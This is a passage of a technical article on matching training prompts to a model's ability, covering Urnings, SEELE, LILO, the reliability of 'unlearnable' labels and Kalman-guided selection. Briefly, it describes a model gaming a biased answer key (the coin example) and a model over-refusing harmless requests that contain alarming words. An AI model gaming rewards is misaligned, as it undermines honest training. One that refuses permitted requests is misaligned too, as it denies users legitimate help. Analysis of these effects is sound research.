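Bolsinova, Maris and colleagues developed a rating system called Urnings to remove this distortion. Hofman, Brinkhuis and colleagues explain it with marbles in *Tracking with (Un)Certainty* (2020). Each child and each item has an urn of green and red marbles, and more green marbles mean a more able child or a harder item. To predict an answer, the computer draws one marble from each urn and repeats the draw until the colours differ. It predicts a pass if the green marble came from the child's urn. When a child's urn is 75% green and an item's is 50% green, the computer predicts a pass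 75% of the time, the same probability as in the Rasch model.

If the prediction matches the child's answer, the urns stay as they are. If the computer predicted a failure but the child passes, the computer proposes replacing a red marble in the child's urn with a green one, and a green marble in the item's urn with a red one.

The computer then compares the probability that it would choose this item for this child before and after the change. If the probability would fall from 2% to 1%, the computer makes the change only half the time, other things being equal. A change that makes a pairing less likely is hard to reverse, because the child will rarely get that item again. Accepting fewer of these changes stops the ratings from drifting apart.

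A larger urn makes the rating more precise. With 60 marbles and a true share of 75% green, the standard error is 5.6 percentage points. With 240 marbles, it is 2.8 points, but each swap moves the rating only a quarter as far. In one simulation with 60 marbles per person, after a person's ability suddenly changed, the rating took 93 answers to come within the 95% interval around the new ability value.

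Hofman and colleagues also applied Urnings to more than 5 million Maths Garden answers, but they could not test the correction for adaptive selection because the Elo system had already chosen the items, so the evidence for the correction comes from simulations. Parallel Elo, a simpler alternative from Bolsinova and colleagues, gives each child and item two ratings, one from odd-numbered answers and one from even-numbered answers. It uses each rating to select the items that update the other, so a rating's errors do not affect which items update it. This also stopped the spreading in simulations, although the ratings remained slightly biased.

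### From children to models

The 75% target does not carry over to language models because its purpose is to keep children practising. A model does not get discouraged, and its developers decide how many prompts it sees. Easy items may also be more useful to children, who can still gain fluency from problems they are sure to solve, while a prompt that a model always passes contributes nothing to a GRPO update. The argument for a 50% target in models is about how much each update can improve the model. SEELE, a method that uses an item response model inside reinforcement learning, is based on this argument.

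The problem of changing ability carries over to training, where it is harder. *Matrix concentration inequalities for time-inhomogeneous Markov chains* (2026) proves that Elo ratings can track changing skills, assuming the skills change independently of the random choice of opponents and the match results. Training violates this assumption by design, because the chosen prompts and the rewards for the answers change the model. Children who learn from practice also violate it, but Maths Garden still works well enough.

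Maths Garden also has thousands of children answering the same items, while a training run usually has one learner, the model. If the model starts to pass a prompt more often, the trainer can tell that the gap between its ability and the prompt's difficulty has changed, but not which of the two moved. The gap is enough to choose the next prompt, but to measure progress the trainer needs fixed questions outside the adaptive loop, like the reference questions in the geography trial.

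Trainers can freeze a model and sample many answers to the same prompt, but a teacher can't do this with a child, who would remember the question. Trainers need a tracking method mainly when fresh rollouts take too much compute, which is the problem Kalman-guided prompt selection addresses.

Maths Garden also had trouble with strategies that work on only some items. For example, a child who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger gets 58 − 23 right and 53 − 28 wrong. Vermeiren and colleagues report that when children use such a strategy, the items it solves fall in difficulty and the others rise, until some children never see the others. The designers now label such items and space them out so that children are less likely to discover the strategy. These findings concern arithmetic and language practice, but something similar could happen in refusal training. If a model refused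 every request containing an alarming word, it would always fail on harmless requests containing that word, and a filter that kept only prompts with middling pass rates would remove the examples that could correct it.

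## SEELE: an item response model inside reinforcement learning

SEELE, a training method from researchers at Peking University, Baidu and other institutions, changes the difficulty of its items, whereas adaptive tests and Maths Garden choose from a fixed bank. The method, described in *Staying in the Sweet Spot* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025), attaches part of a worked solution to each mathematics problem as a hint. It uses an item response model to predict how much of the solution to reveal so that the language model solves the problem half the time.

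Earlier work had used item response theory to choose training data rather than alter it. Lalor and Yu (2020), in *Dynamic Data Selection for Curriculum Learning via Ability Estimation*, estimated the difficulty b of each training example from the answers of many other models. They re-estimated the model's ability θ during training and trained it only on examples whose b was no higher than θ. Very easy examples stayed in because there was no minimum difficulty. *ZPD Detector* (2026) matches training data to the ability of large language models.

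### Finding the right hint

SEELE uses the three-parameter model, with ability θ, difficulty b, discrimination a and floor c. Li and colleagues assume that a problem's difficulty falls in a straight line as the hint gets longer. If h is the share of the solution revealed and b₀ is the difficulty without a hint, then b = b₀ − (k/a)h. Substituting this into the three-parameter formula gives the predicted pass rate:

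P = c + (1 − c) σ(k(h + μ)), where μ = a(θ − b₀)/k

The number k sets how steeply accuracy rises with hint length, and μ measures the model's ability relative to the unhinted problem. When c is zero, the predicted pass rate is 50% at h = −μ. As the model improves, μ rises and the required hint gets shorter.

SEELE fits a new curve for each problem at every training step that uses the problem. It divides 32 rollouts into four rounds of eight. Suppose the worked solution has five steps. In the first pass through the data, SEELE begins by revealing all but the last step, so h = 0.8, and the model solves the problem in seven of eight rollouts. One result cannot determine the curve, so the next hint is a rough guess. Suppose it is three steps long (h = 0.6) and three of eight rollouts succeed.

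Before fitting the curve, SEELE adds two assumed points, 0% accuracy with no hint and 100% with the whole solution. The least-squares fit then has k ≈ 12.4, μ ≈ −0.64 and c = 0. The curve crosses 50% at h = 0.64, or 3.2 steps, which SEELE rounds to three for the next round. On this curve, three steps give a pass rate of 37% and four give 88%, and no whole number of steps gives a rate in between. Li and colleagues acknowledge that short solutions make control over the pass rate coarser. Across a whole batch these errors tend to cancel out, and in their experiments average accuracy was very close to 50% by the third and fourth rounds.

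If the model solves the problem four times in each of the last two rounds, it has 18 correct rollouts out of 32. SEELE pools all 32 and subtracts their average reward, 0.56, from each reward, without dividing by the standard deviation. Every correct rollout therefore has an advantage of +0.44, whether the hint contained three steps of the solution or four. The reinforcement update applies only to the words the model wrote itself. A separate term with a small weight trains the model to reproduce the hint.

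The S-shaped curve describes real problems fairly well. Li and colleagues sampled 100 rollouts at each hint length and found that the three-parameter model explained 93% of the variation in accuracy, compared with 69% for a straight line.

### Why the target is 50%

The argument for 50% starts from a limit on how much one update can improve a model on one prompt. Training reduces a loss, which here is the expected reward with its sign reversed, plus a penalty of strength β for changing the model's responses. Let g be the gradient of the pass rate p, meaning how fast p changes as each of the model's parameters changes, and let d be the change that an update makes to the parameters. For a small update:

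fall in loss ≈ gᵀd − (β/2) dᵀFd

The first term is the rise in the pass rate and the second is the penalty. F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much a small change in the parameters alters the probabilities of the model's responses. The best possible update is d = F⁻¹g/β, and it gives:

fall in loss ≈ gᵀF⁻¹g / (2β)

The Cramér-Rao bound now provides a ceiling. It is a theorem in statistics that any unbiased estimate of a quantity has a variance of at least gᵀF⁻¹g, where g is the gradient of that quantity. Statisticians normally use it to find the best precision that their data allow. Li and colleagues use it in reverse. The reward for a single rollout, 1 or 0, is an unbiased estimate of the pass rate, and its variance is p(1 − p). So gᵀF⁻¹g cannot be larger than p(1 − p), and:

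fall in loss ≤ p(1 − p) / (2β)

The ceiling is highest at p = 0.5 and falls to zero at p = 0 and p = 1. The penalty limits how much the probabilities of responses can change proportionally. If only one response in a hundred is right, even doubling the probability of right responses raises the pass rate by just one percentage point. Li and colleagues also derive a more complicated bound for several successive updates, and it too peaks at p = 0.5.

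### How the bound differs from item information

Both this bound and the information of a Rasch item contain p(1 − p). In testing, p(1 − p) is the amount of information the item provides if the Rasch model fits, whereas in training it sets an upper limit, and actual progress can be anywhere below that. A prompt reaches the limit only if some update can raise the probabilities of all the right responses by one factor and lower those of all the wrong responses by another.

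*LILO* (Foster, Sims and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of asking a model whether a flipped coin landed heads or tails. The pass rate is 50%, so the ceiling is at its maximum, but there is nothing to learn. If the answer key always lists heads, the model can raise its reward by learning to answer heads, without learning anything about coins.

The training bound also has no counterpart to discrimination. Two prompts with the same pass rate have the same bound, even if training on one of them teaches the model a method that solves hundreds of other problems. This omission is serious because training on one prompt often helps with others. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) reports that on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repair tasks, performance rose as much on tasks left out of training as on those included. In SEELE, the bound applies to the problem with its hint, but the final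 tests give no hints.

The preference for 50% also depends partly on the scale of measurement. *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis, 2026) analyses an idealized model that can shift probability freely between responses. Its pass rate p changes at the rate p(1 − p)w/β, where w is the weight the training algorithm gives the prompt. On the Rasch scale, where p = σ(θ − b), the gap θ − b therefore grows at the rate w/β. With equal weights, a prompt at 10% moves along that scale as fast as a prompt at 50%, and its pass rate rises more slowly only because the Rasch curve is flatter at 10%.

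### What GRPO's division does

Each prompt gets only a few rollouts during training, and if they all score the same, the group contributes nothing. With eight rollouts, the probability of this is p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸. Heckel and colleagues calculate how strongly each algorithm weights the difference between right and wrong responses. For RLOO, which subtracts the average reward of the other rollouts, the weight is p(1 − p). GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which changes the weight to √(p(1 − p)). The last two columns of the table show each weight as a share of its value at p = 50%.

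| Pass rate | Chance that all 8 rollouts score alike | Relative signal, RLOO | Relative signal, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 30% | 6% | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| 10% | 43% | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| 5% | 66% | 0.19 | 0.44 |
| 1% | 92% | 0.04 | 0.20 |

The division makes the choice of difficulty matter less. At a pass rate of 10%, the signal is 60% of its maximum instead of 36%. But the GRPO column assumes many rollouts. With eight, many groups contain no successes, which lowers the figure at 10% to about 45%. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) explains the same effect by showing that GRPO comes close to maximizing arcsin(√p) instead of p, and this function rises steeply near p = 0 and p = 1. SEELE leaves out the division, so the p(1 − p) argument fits SEELE better than it fits standard GRPO.

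### What SEELE gained, and what the hints contributed

Li and colleagues trained on about 22,000 mathematics problems that the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B had failed in all eight attempts. DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, wrote the worked solutions. The table gives average scores on six mathematics benchmarks and on three out-of-domain tests of science and general knowledge.

| Model | Mathematics: GRPO | Mathematics: SEELE | Out-of-domain: GRPO | Out-of-domain: SEELE |
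|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 24.2 | 34.2 | 37.7 | 42.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 30.4 | 42.2 | 51.0 | 53.2 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 4.2 | 10.4 | 32.1 | 39.1 |
| Mathstral-7B | 31.8 | 42.7 | 54.0 | 57.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 55.7 | 59.0 | 53.2 | 58.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.0 | 63.9 | 57.1 | 58.4 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 67.5 | 68.5 | 72.7 | 73.8 |

The 10.0-point gain the paper highlights is for Qwen2.5-1.5B. The three models with the best mathematics scores after GRPO gained only 1.0 to 3.9 points in mathematics.

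The choice of training problems probably made plain GRPO look weak. A 1.5-billion-parameter model will fail most of the problems that a model several times its size could not solve, and GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. Li and colleagues trained every method on the same problems, which is fair in one sense, but a developer without worked solutions would have picked easier problems, and GRPO trained on those would have been a harder baseline to beat.

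Experiments on the 1.5-billion-parameter model help separate the effect of having hints from that of choosing their length well. A fixed hint of one step gave a mathematics average of 24.0, no better than GRPO without hints. Fixed hints of two, three or four steps gave 31.5 to 31.7, and hints of random length gave 32.1. Choosing the length with a straight-line model raised the average to 33.1, and using the three-parameter item response model raised it to 34.2. Random hints therefore provided 7.9 of the 10 points gained over GRPO without hints. The item response model added 1.1 points over the straight line, not much more than the 0.6-point difference between runs with four and eight rounds.

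Careful matching seemed to matter more on the out-of-domain tests than in mathematics. Random hints scored 38.4, only 0.7 points above GRPO, while SEELE scored 42.6. But fixed two-step hints reached 40.7. Random hints had beaten fixed ones in mathematics, and it is hard to see why the order should reverse here. Some of these differences may be noise.

Hints make hard problems solvable often enough for reinforcement learning to work, and they also show the model a stronger model's reasoning. Li and colleagues did not run SEELE without the term that trains the model to reproduce the hint, so it is unknown how much of the gain comes from imitation. Imitation cannot explain all of it, because ordinary supervised training on the worked solutions reached only 25.8.

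The SEELE paper also tested the 50% target by varying the target accuracy from 25% to 75%. Performance was best at 50% and declined gradually and about equally in both directions. This is good evidence for the target within SEELE, although a higher target also means longer hints.

### Choosing prompts near the middle

LILO, SPEED-RL and online difficulty filtering leave the prompts unchanged and select those with middling pass rates. In LILO, the model attempts each question eight times, and the trainer keeps the quarter with the highest p(1 − p), where p is the pass rate. Foster and colleagues call this quantity learnability. They tested LILO with three reinforcement learning algorithms on mathematics. Final test accuracy rose by 1.6 to 2.7 points, and LILO matched the best accuracy of ordinary training in 1.5 to 3.3 times fewer steps. The extra sampling slows each step, in one setup from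 220 seconds to 280, but not by enough to cancel the benefit.

LILO did not improve how well learning carried over from training questions to test questions. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy neared 95% in training but stayed below 60% on the test. LILO raised training accuracy faster but left the ratio between training and test accuracy unchanged. When Foster and colleagues applied it to a model that had already been through extensive reinforcement learning, they still found plenty of questions with middling pass rates, but training on them barely helped.

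Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *SPEED-RL*, reduce the computation needed for sampling by generating a few rollouts first and completing the group only if the results are mixed. They report reaching the same accuracy two to six times faster on mathematics benchmarks. They also argue that the signal-to-noise ratio of an update is below 4Np(1 − p), where N is the number of rollouts and p is the pass rate. They prove this only for pass rates below 25% or above 75%, so the result supports avoiding the extremes but does not show that 50% is better than 30%. In September 2025 they added a notice that they were investigating an issue and that the results might change, so their speed figures deserve less weight.

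Bae and colleagues compared different cut-offs for their filter on a 3-billion-parameter model. The average score on five mathematics benchmarks was 26.3 without filtering and 27.3 when they removed only the prompts whose rollouts were all right or all wrong. It was 29.8 when they kept only prompts with pass rates between 20% and 80%, 30.1 for 30% to 70%, and 29.9 for 40% to 60%. Narrowing the band beyond 20–80% made little difference, much as an adaptive test loses little by using slightly mismatched items. The narrowest band needed many more rollouts to fill each batch.

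Filters that removed only easy or only hard prompts scored 23.8 to 25.9, below plain GRPO. Bae and colleagues conclude that training needs a balance of successes and failures. Noise may also explain some of the drop, because removing only the prompts that the model always failed lowered the average by 1.4 points, although those prompts contribute almost nothing to a GRPO update.

### The case for harder prompts

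Prompts that start out hard can be the best choice when a trainer picks a fixed set in advance. Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025), in *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, trained models with GRPO on the 10% of examples that the base model failed most often, and report gains of up to 47% on reasoning tasks. Easy examples gave gains of 3% to 15%. This is compatible with the 50% target, because an example with a starting pass rate of 10% can pass through the productive middle range as the model improves, while one that starts at 80% soon stops producing failures. The starting pass rate matters less for LILO or online filtering, which keep choosing new prompts.

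A stronger challenge is that the best weighting depends on whether training is measured in updates or rollouts. Heckel and colleagues show that in their idealized model, GRPO's weighting reaches a target pass rate in the fewest updates. But when successes are rare, the trainer also has to generate many rollouts before finding one. The weighting that reaches the target in the fewest rollouts favours hard prompts.

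They tested several such weightings on a 3-billion-parameter model that began with 2.5% accuracy on arithmetic puzzles. Accuracy reached about 80%, compared with 74% for GRPO. On two mathematics datasets where the models began at 30% to 40% accuracy, the weightings made no noticeable difference. Favouring hard prompts therefore seems most useful when a model starts with very low accuracy.

The formula that Bae and colleagues use to justify their filter also favours harder prompts when the penalty is weak. It measures the distance between the starting model and the best model that the penalty allows, and is approximately proportional to p(1 − p) only when the penalty is strong. The exact expression peaks at a pass rate of 42% when β = 1 and at 10% when β = 0.1. This distance shows how much the model has left to learn, whereas the bound from Li and colleagues describes how much it can learn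 in one update. The hardest solvable prompts can therefore offer the most total improvement and also be the slowest to learn from.

The best difficulty also depends on how many attempts the model will have when people use it. Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) finds that training on hard problems raises pass@k when k is large, while training on easy ones lowers it. Prolonged training on hard problems also makes the model forget easy ones, which lowers its success rate on a single attempt. *Don't Let Gains FADE* likewise finds that GRPO makes easy prompts easier but does little for hard ones, so extra attempts help less than before. SEELE, by contrast, beat GRPO on Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 3.3 points in mathematics at both one attempt and sixteen.

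Training on extremely hard prompts can also give a model bad habits. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) trained models on single problems and examined which internal features grew stronger. Hard problems mostly strengthened features associated with wordy connecting phrases, and responses got longer without including more calculation. Training on a single problem is unusual, so this may not happen with large, varied datasets.

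Other results suggest that the combination of prompts matters as well as their individual pass rates. In *Beyond Variance* (2026), training on one easy and one hard mathematics problem worked better than training on prompts chosen for middling pass rates. The rare success on the hard problem and the rare failure on the easy one both received large weights. *POPE* (2026) finds that adding a closely related easy problem slightly speeds up learning on a hard one, while an unrelated easy problem slows it down substantially. Giving the model guidance on the hard problem worked better than either, which supports SEELE's use of hints. A method that selects each prompt by its own pass rate cannot account for these interactions.

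## Unlearnable or unmeasured: how reliable difficulty labels are

Methods that select prompts by pass rate estimate that rate from a few rollouts, often eight, so repeating the rollouts with the same model and prompt can give a different estimate. A recent dispute about "unlearnable" prompts shows how much this variation can matter.

### Prompts that earn rewards without improving

*The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (Chen, He and Zhao, 2026) describes mathematics problems that a model did not get better at, even though they occasionally earned a reward during training. This is stranger than a model learning nothing from a prompt that it always fails, which is expected with GRPO.

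The researchers trained three models with GRPO, three times each, and tracked the hard problems, which each model initially solved less than 10% of the time. They called a problem unlearnable if the trained model solved it in fewer than 10% of 32 rollouts in all three runs, excluding problems on which the model earned no reward in at least one run. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, 30% of the hard problems were unlearnable, 26% were learnable, and 24% were excluded. The remaining 20% switched between learnable and unlearnable from run to run.

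Chen and colleagues tried several remedies. They made sure each group contained one correct rollout, loosened GRPO's limits on update size, and trained on the unlearnable problems alone with 64 rollouts each. They also trained the model directly on correct solutions from a larger model. None of this closed the gap. When they broke the problems into easier parts, the model learned the parts but still failed the original problems.

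Chen and colleagues found two possible reasons why some problems were unlearnable. Correct rollouts on these problems changed the model's parameters in directions that had little in common with the changes from other problems, so progress on other problems did not carry over. Many correct answers also came from bad reasoning. When asked for the volume of a region in space, for example, the model described a flat square, multiplied its area by one eighth without explanation, and got the correct answer, 32. Such passes belong to the guessing floor and give training no sound method to reinforce. The researchers concluded that the model represents unlearnable problems badly and that reinforcement learning can do little to fix this.

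### Slow learning

Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-0.5B and 1,023 problems from MATH, a standard set of competition problems. They trained the model five times with different random seeds, using eight rollouts per prompt. They used Chen and colleagues' published lists of easy, learnable and unlearnable problems to compare progress.

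The average pass rate on the 156 problems labeled unlearnable rose by 3.3 percentage points per 100 training steps, compared with 11.0 points for the learnable problems and 36.7 for the easy ones. It rose in all five runs. Tests with 256 rollouts per problem, before and after training, showed a larger total gain of 12 to 13 points.

*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* also gives evidence that hard problems are slow to learn rather than impossible, in a model six times as large. Training only on hard MATH problems barely raised the reward on those problems, but as training continued, the model solved a growing share of previously unsolved test problems within 128 attempts.

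Some of the slow improvement may be memorization. Chen and colleagues noticed that in longer runs, the reward on some unlearnable problems rose sharply while accuracy on separate validation problems fell. Chakma and colleagues also measured the slow improvement on training problems.

Their re-analysis is also limited because Chakma and colleagues retrained only one small model and cut responses off at 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words), whereas the original study allowed 5,120. The shorter cap hurts performance most on hard problems. Testing with the longer cap changed the list of hard problems no more than repeating the test did, but they did not repeat the training with it, so the one-third figure might be different under the original settings.

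They also found a flaw in the evidence about update directions. The direction for each problem is an average over its correct rollouts, and averaging over only a few adds noise that makes directions look less alike than they are. A typical unlearnable problem had only 8 correct rollouts out of 200, compared with 65 for an easy problem. In the original kind of comparison, easy problems were 2.3 times as similar to one another as unlearnable problems were. With 11 correct rollouts for every problem, the ratio fell to 1.5, so the original evidence is weaker than it looked, but some difference remains. Only 28 of the 71 unlearnable problems had enough correct rollouts for this comparison, and these were the easier ones, so 1.5 is not a corrected figure for the whole group.

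A shortage of usable updates also doesn't fully explain the slow learning. Unlearnable problems contributed to an average of 2.1 updates per run, compared with 3.1 for learnable ones. But 35 of the 156 unlearnable problems contributed at least as often as the average learnable problem and still improved slowly. Faulty reasoning behind the rewarded answers remains a possible explanation, which Chakma and colleagues could not check because they did not save the responses from training.

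### How the list of hard prompts changed

The list of unlearnable prompts was much less stable than the slow-learning effect. Chakma and colleagues tested a single fixed version of the model 128 times on each prompt and found 292 prompts with pass rates of 10% or less. They then applied the published rule to their five runs, removing every prompt that had earned no reward in at least one run, which left 74 prompts. Removing only the prompts that never earned a reward in any of the five runs left 228, and using any single run left between 145 and 150.

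The rule matters so much because a solvable prompt can easily earn no reward in a run by chance. Each run sampled each prompt about 53 times. If a prompt's pass rate stays at 1%, it has a 59% chance of earning no reward in a run. It has only a 1% chance of earning a reward in all five runs, as the published rule requires, but a 93% chance of earning one in at least one run. Of the 218 prompts that the published rule excluded, the model later solved 116 at least once in 128 attempts.

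Requiring every run to label a prompt as hard also distorts the list. With 32 rollouts and a 10% cut-off, a prompt counts as hard if the model passes it at most three times. A prompt with a true pass rate of 5% gets this label 93% of the time in one run, but only 68% of the time in all five of five runs. Adding runs therefore shrinks the list toward prompts with no chance of success, which the no-reward rule removes, rather than making it converge on the prompts with pass rates below 10%.

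Chakma and colleagues measured the agreement between two lists by dividing the number of prompts on both by the number on at least one. Two lists of 150 prompts with an agreement of 0.63 share 116 prompts. With 32 rollouts per prompt, agreement was 0.75 between lists from separately trained models and 0.80 between lists from two tests of one unchanged model. Disagreement was therefore 0.25 and 0.20, so resampling the same model reproduced about 81% of the apparent difference between training runs.

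### What eight rollouts can show

With eight rollouts and a 10% cut-off, a prompt is labeled hard only if all eight fail, since even one pass is 12.5%. If the true pass rate is p, the chance that all eight fail is (1 − p)⁸. A prompt with a true pass rate of 20% is well above the cut-off but is still labeled hard 17% of the time. A prompt with a true pass rate of 5% should be labeled hard, but 34% of the time it isn't. If a trainer tests the second prompt twice, the two labels differ 45% of the time.

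To predict the agreement between two whole lists, let q be the chance that a prompt gets the hard label. It appears on both lists with probability q² and on at least one with probability 2q − q². Adding up each quantity over all prompts and dividing the first total by the second gives the expected agreement. Chakma and colleagues estimated the spread of true pass rates from their 128-rollout tests and obtained these figures:

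| Rollouts per prompt | Predicted agreement | Measured agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.63 | not measured |
| 16 | 0.73 | not measured |
| 32 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 40 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| 64 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| 128 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 242 | 0.90 | not measured |
| 2,111 | 0.95 | not measured |

They recorded the predictions for 40 and 64 rollouts before running those tests, and both results fell within the predicted ranges. The figures for 242 and 2,111 rollouts are extrapolations and much less certain. Even 242 rollouts would be more than four times as many as each prompt received in a whole training run.

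More rollouts do not always raise the predicted agreement, because the number of passes must be a whole number. The predicted agreement is 0.74 with 10 rollouts and 0.72 with 19. Both tests allow one pass, which is 10% of 10 rollouts but only about 5% of 19, so the second test is stricter.

Pooling the rollouts helps. Using all 128 together gave an agreement of 0.88, while splitting them into four tests of 32 and requiring the hard label in all four gave 0.79.

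The required number of rollouts depends on how many prompts lie near the cut-off. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) shows a similar pattern for individual grading criteria. Pass rates from two separate sets of eight rollouts correlated at 0.94 or higher over all criteria, but at only about 0.71 over those with uncertain outcomes. Difficulty-matched training selects uncertain prompts, so a high average reliability can overstate how reliable the labels are for those prompts.

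### How many people calibrate a test question

Human testing programmes use much larger samples. *Sample Size and Item Calibration Stability* (Linacre, 1994) recommends about 30 people per Rasch item to estimate its difficulty to within one unit with 95% confidence, 100 people for half a unit, and 250 for high-stakes tests. It also gives a rule of thumb that each item needs at least eight correct and eight incorrect answers. A prompt with a 50% pass rate would need about 16 rollouts to meet this, and one with a 5% pass rate would need about 160.

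In 2005 the NCLEX-RN, the adaptive licensing exam for American nurses, tried each new item on 400 candidates, down from 500. *The impact of differing field-testing procedures on the accuracy of item calibrations* (Kingsbury, 2005) simulated the change and found that the average error in difficulty rose only from about 0.10 to 0.11 units. Stopping an item's trial once 25 more answers changed the estimate by less than 0.005 was less accurate, with an average error of about 0.15. For comparison, eight rollouts on a perfectly matched prompt give a standard error of 0.71 units.

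Trainers do not always need this much precision. A testing programme may use an item's difficulty estimate for years to make decisions about thousands of people, while a trainer may use a pass rate for a single update. Even a very precise pass rate would soon be out of date because the model changes.

### When a noisy label is good enough

Noise does little harm if a filter acts only on the rollouts it has just generated. An online filter that skips a prompt after eight failures loses nothing from that group, whatever the true pass rate, and can try the prompt again later.

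Noisy difficulty labels also seem to do little harm when they are used only for rough selection before training. Chakma and colleagues removed either the 218 prompts that all five runs had labelled hard or the 404 that at least one run had labelled hard. They estimated that removing the 404 lost more than five times as much usable training signal. Yet accuracy on 500 unseen MATH problems was 31.2% with 218 prompts removed, 31.0% with 404 removed and 31.4% with none removed. The experiment could not reliably detect differences of less than about half a point, so small effects are possible.

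In human testing, too, errors in individual items can have little effect on an average. The National Assessment of Educational Progress, which measures the attainment of American pupils, normally requires at least 2,000 pupils per item. *Impact of Per-Item Sample Size on Group-Score Proficiency Estimates* (Xi and Mazzeo, 2023) used simulations of its mathematics test and found that errors in the item estimates added fairly little to the uncertainty of group scores.

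Permanent exclusion is riskier because a wrongly rejected prompt is never tried again. Before reinforcement learning, *Motif-2-12.7B-Reasoning* (2025) ran five rollouts on each prompt and dropped those the model failed every time. This rule has a 33% chance of discarding a prompt with a 20% pass rate. *VeriGraph* (2026) describes a similar filter with eight rollouts. Developers with plenty of prompts may not miss the ones they lose, but such a filter can remove hard prompts that would have become useful as the model improved.

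The risk is greater if a system checks prompts repeatedly and removes them at the first extreme result. With eight rollouts per check, a prompt with a constant 20% pass rate has an 84% chance of failing every rollout in at least one of ten checks. *Learning-Zone Energy* (2026) reports that a method with this kind of removal did substantially worse on out-of-distribution tests. The paper attributes this to disruption of the mix of training prompts, but mistaken labels may also have contributed.

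A trainer can reduce these errors by requiring more failures. *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026) calls a problem unsolvable only after 64 failed attempts. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time would fail all 64 less than 4% of the time. To use less compute, Chakma and colleagues stopped sampling a prompt once its label was clear enough, much like a pass-fail adaptive exam, with a limit of 64 rollouts. Compared with a fixed 32 rollouts, this reduced the average to about 20 and the share of wrong labels from 6.7% to 4.9%. The trained models' accuracy changed by less than 0.8 points.

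Scientific claims about particular prompts need more reliable labels than rough selection does. With eight rollouts, uncertainty about which prompts were unlearnable alone gave the similarity ratio a 95% range 0.41 wide. A researcher could therefore find a noticeably stronger or weaker effect just by testing the same model again.

Refusal labels are noisy too. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave four models 876 harmful requests and sampled 20 responses to each request at various randomness settings. Each response was labeled as refusal, partial compliance or full compliance, and 18% to 28% of requests received more than one label, depending on the model. Some of this variation came from the judge models, two of which agreed on only 89% of labels. The instability also varied widely by topic. For Llama 3.1 8B, the most common label covered fewer than 16 of the 20 responses on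 89% of copyright requests, but on none of the 15 self-harm requests. A filter that kept prompts with middling refusal rates would therefore select many copyright requests and very few about self-harm.

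## Kalman-guided prompt selection: tracking difficulty while the model changes

Stored pass rates go out of date as training changes the model. In *Efficient RLVR Scheduling via Graph-Structured Online Difficulty Estimation*, Liu, Tian and colleagues (2026) measured a 1.5-billion-parameter model's pass rates on its training problems once, before reinforcement learning in mathematics. These figures were off by an average of 12 percentage points early in training and 15 points near the end.

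Trainers can filter prompts by fresh rollouts instead, but this takes a lot of compute. In *Kalman Meets Curriculum*, Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026) trained four models on mathematics with dynamic sampling, a common filter that drops only the prompts whose rollouts all pass or all fail. Dynamic sampling used 3.5 to 7.8 times as many rollouts as ordinary training.

Predicting each prompt's current pass rate from rollouts that training has already produced uses less compute. Experiments on these methods cover skills such as mathematics, arithmetic puzzles, geometry and programming, but do not test refusals or values.

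### MoPPS: counts that fade

Qu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompt Difficulty Be Online Predicted for Accelerating RL Finetuning*, introduced Model Predictive Prompt Selection (MoPPS). It gives each prompt a Beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each possible pass rate is. Two numbers define the curve. They work like running counts of passes (α) and failures (β), and the average pass rate is α/(α + β). Both start at 1, which makes every pass rate equally plausible. After s passes in n rollouts, the new values are:

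α_new = λα + (1 − λ) + s

β_new = λβ + (1 − λ) + (n − s)

The forgetting factor λ reduces the weight of older results. Suppose λ = 0.5 and a new prompt gets two passes in eight rollouts. Then α = 3 and β = 7, so the estimated pass rate is 30%. If the next eight rollouts include six passes, α = 8 and β = 6, and the estimate rises to 57%. Without forgetting (λ = 1), it would be 50%.

MoPPS draws one random value from each candidate prompt's distribution and trains on the prompts whose values are closest to 0.5. A prompt with little history has a wide distribution, so it sometimes gets a value near 0.5 even if its average is far away. This gives MoPPS a chance to correct a bad early estimate.

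With a 7-billion-parameter model trained on MATH, MoPPS reached an average of 62.2 on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 62.4 for dynamic sampling and 59.3 for randomly chosen prompts. It used a quarter as many rollouts as dynamic sampling. Qu and colleagues also tried keeping the estimates fixed at the values they had before training. On a smaller model, this worked fairly well at first, but accuracy later declined as the estimates went out of date.

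The weakness of MoPPS is that it applies its forgetting factor to a prompt only when it selects that prompt. If it last selected a prompt 100 steps ago, that prompt's distribution is still as wide as it was then, however much the model has changed. The factor is also the same after a large update as after a small one. Qu and colleagues had to choose it separately for each task. They turned forgetting off for MATH, where they considered training fairly stable, but doing the same on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, clearly lowered performance.

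### KGPS: uncertainty that grows with each update

Zhu and colleagues propose Kalman-Guided Prompt Selection (KGPS), named after the Kalman filter, which engineers use to track moving objects from noisy measurements. KGPS tracks changes in a prompt's log-odds of success, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the pass rate. In the Rasch model, these log-odds equal θ − b, the model's ability minus the prompt's difficulty.

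KGPS treats the log-odds as a random walk: each training step may move them up or down by an unknown amount. It stores an estimate m and a variance V for each prompt. After every step, it adds a drift term Q to the variance of every prompt, including those it did not select. Q increases with the size of the change in the model's parameters. The equations make Q proportional to that size, but the paper's comparison with a fixed Q uses its square, so it is unclear which version produced the results.

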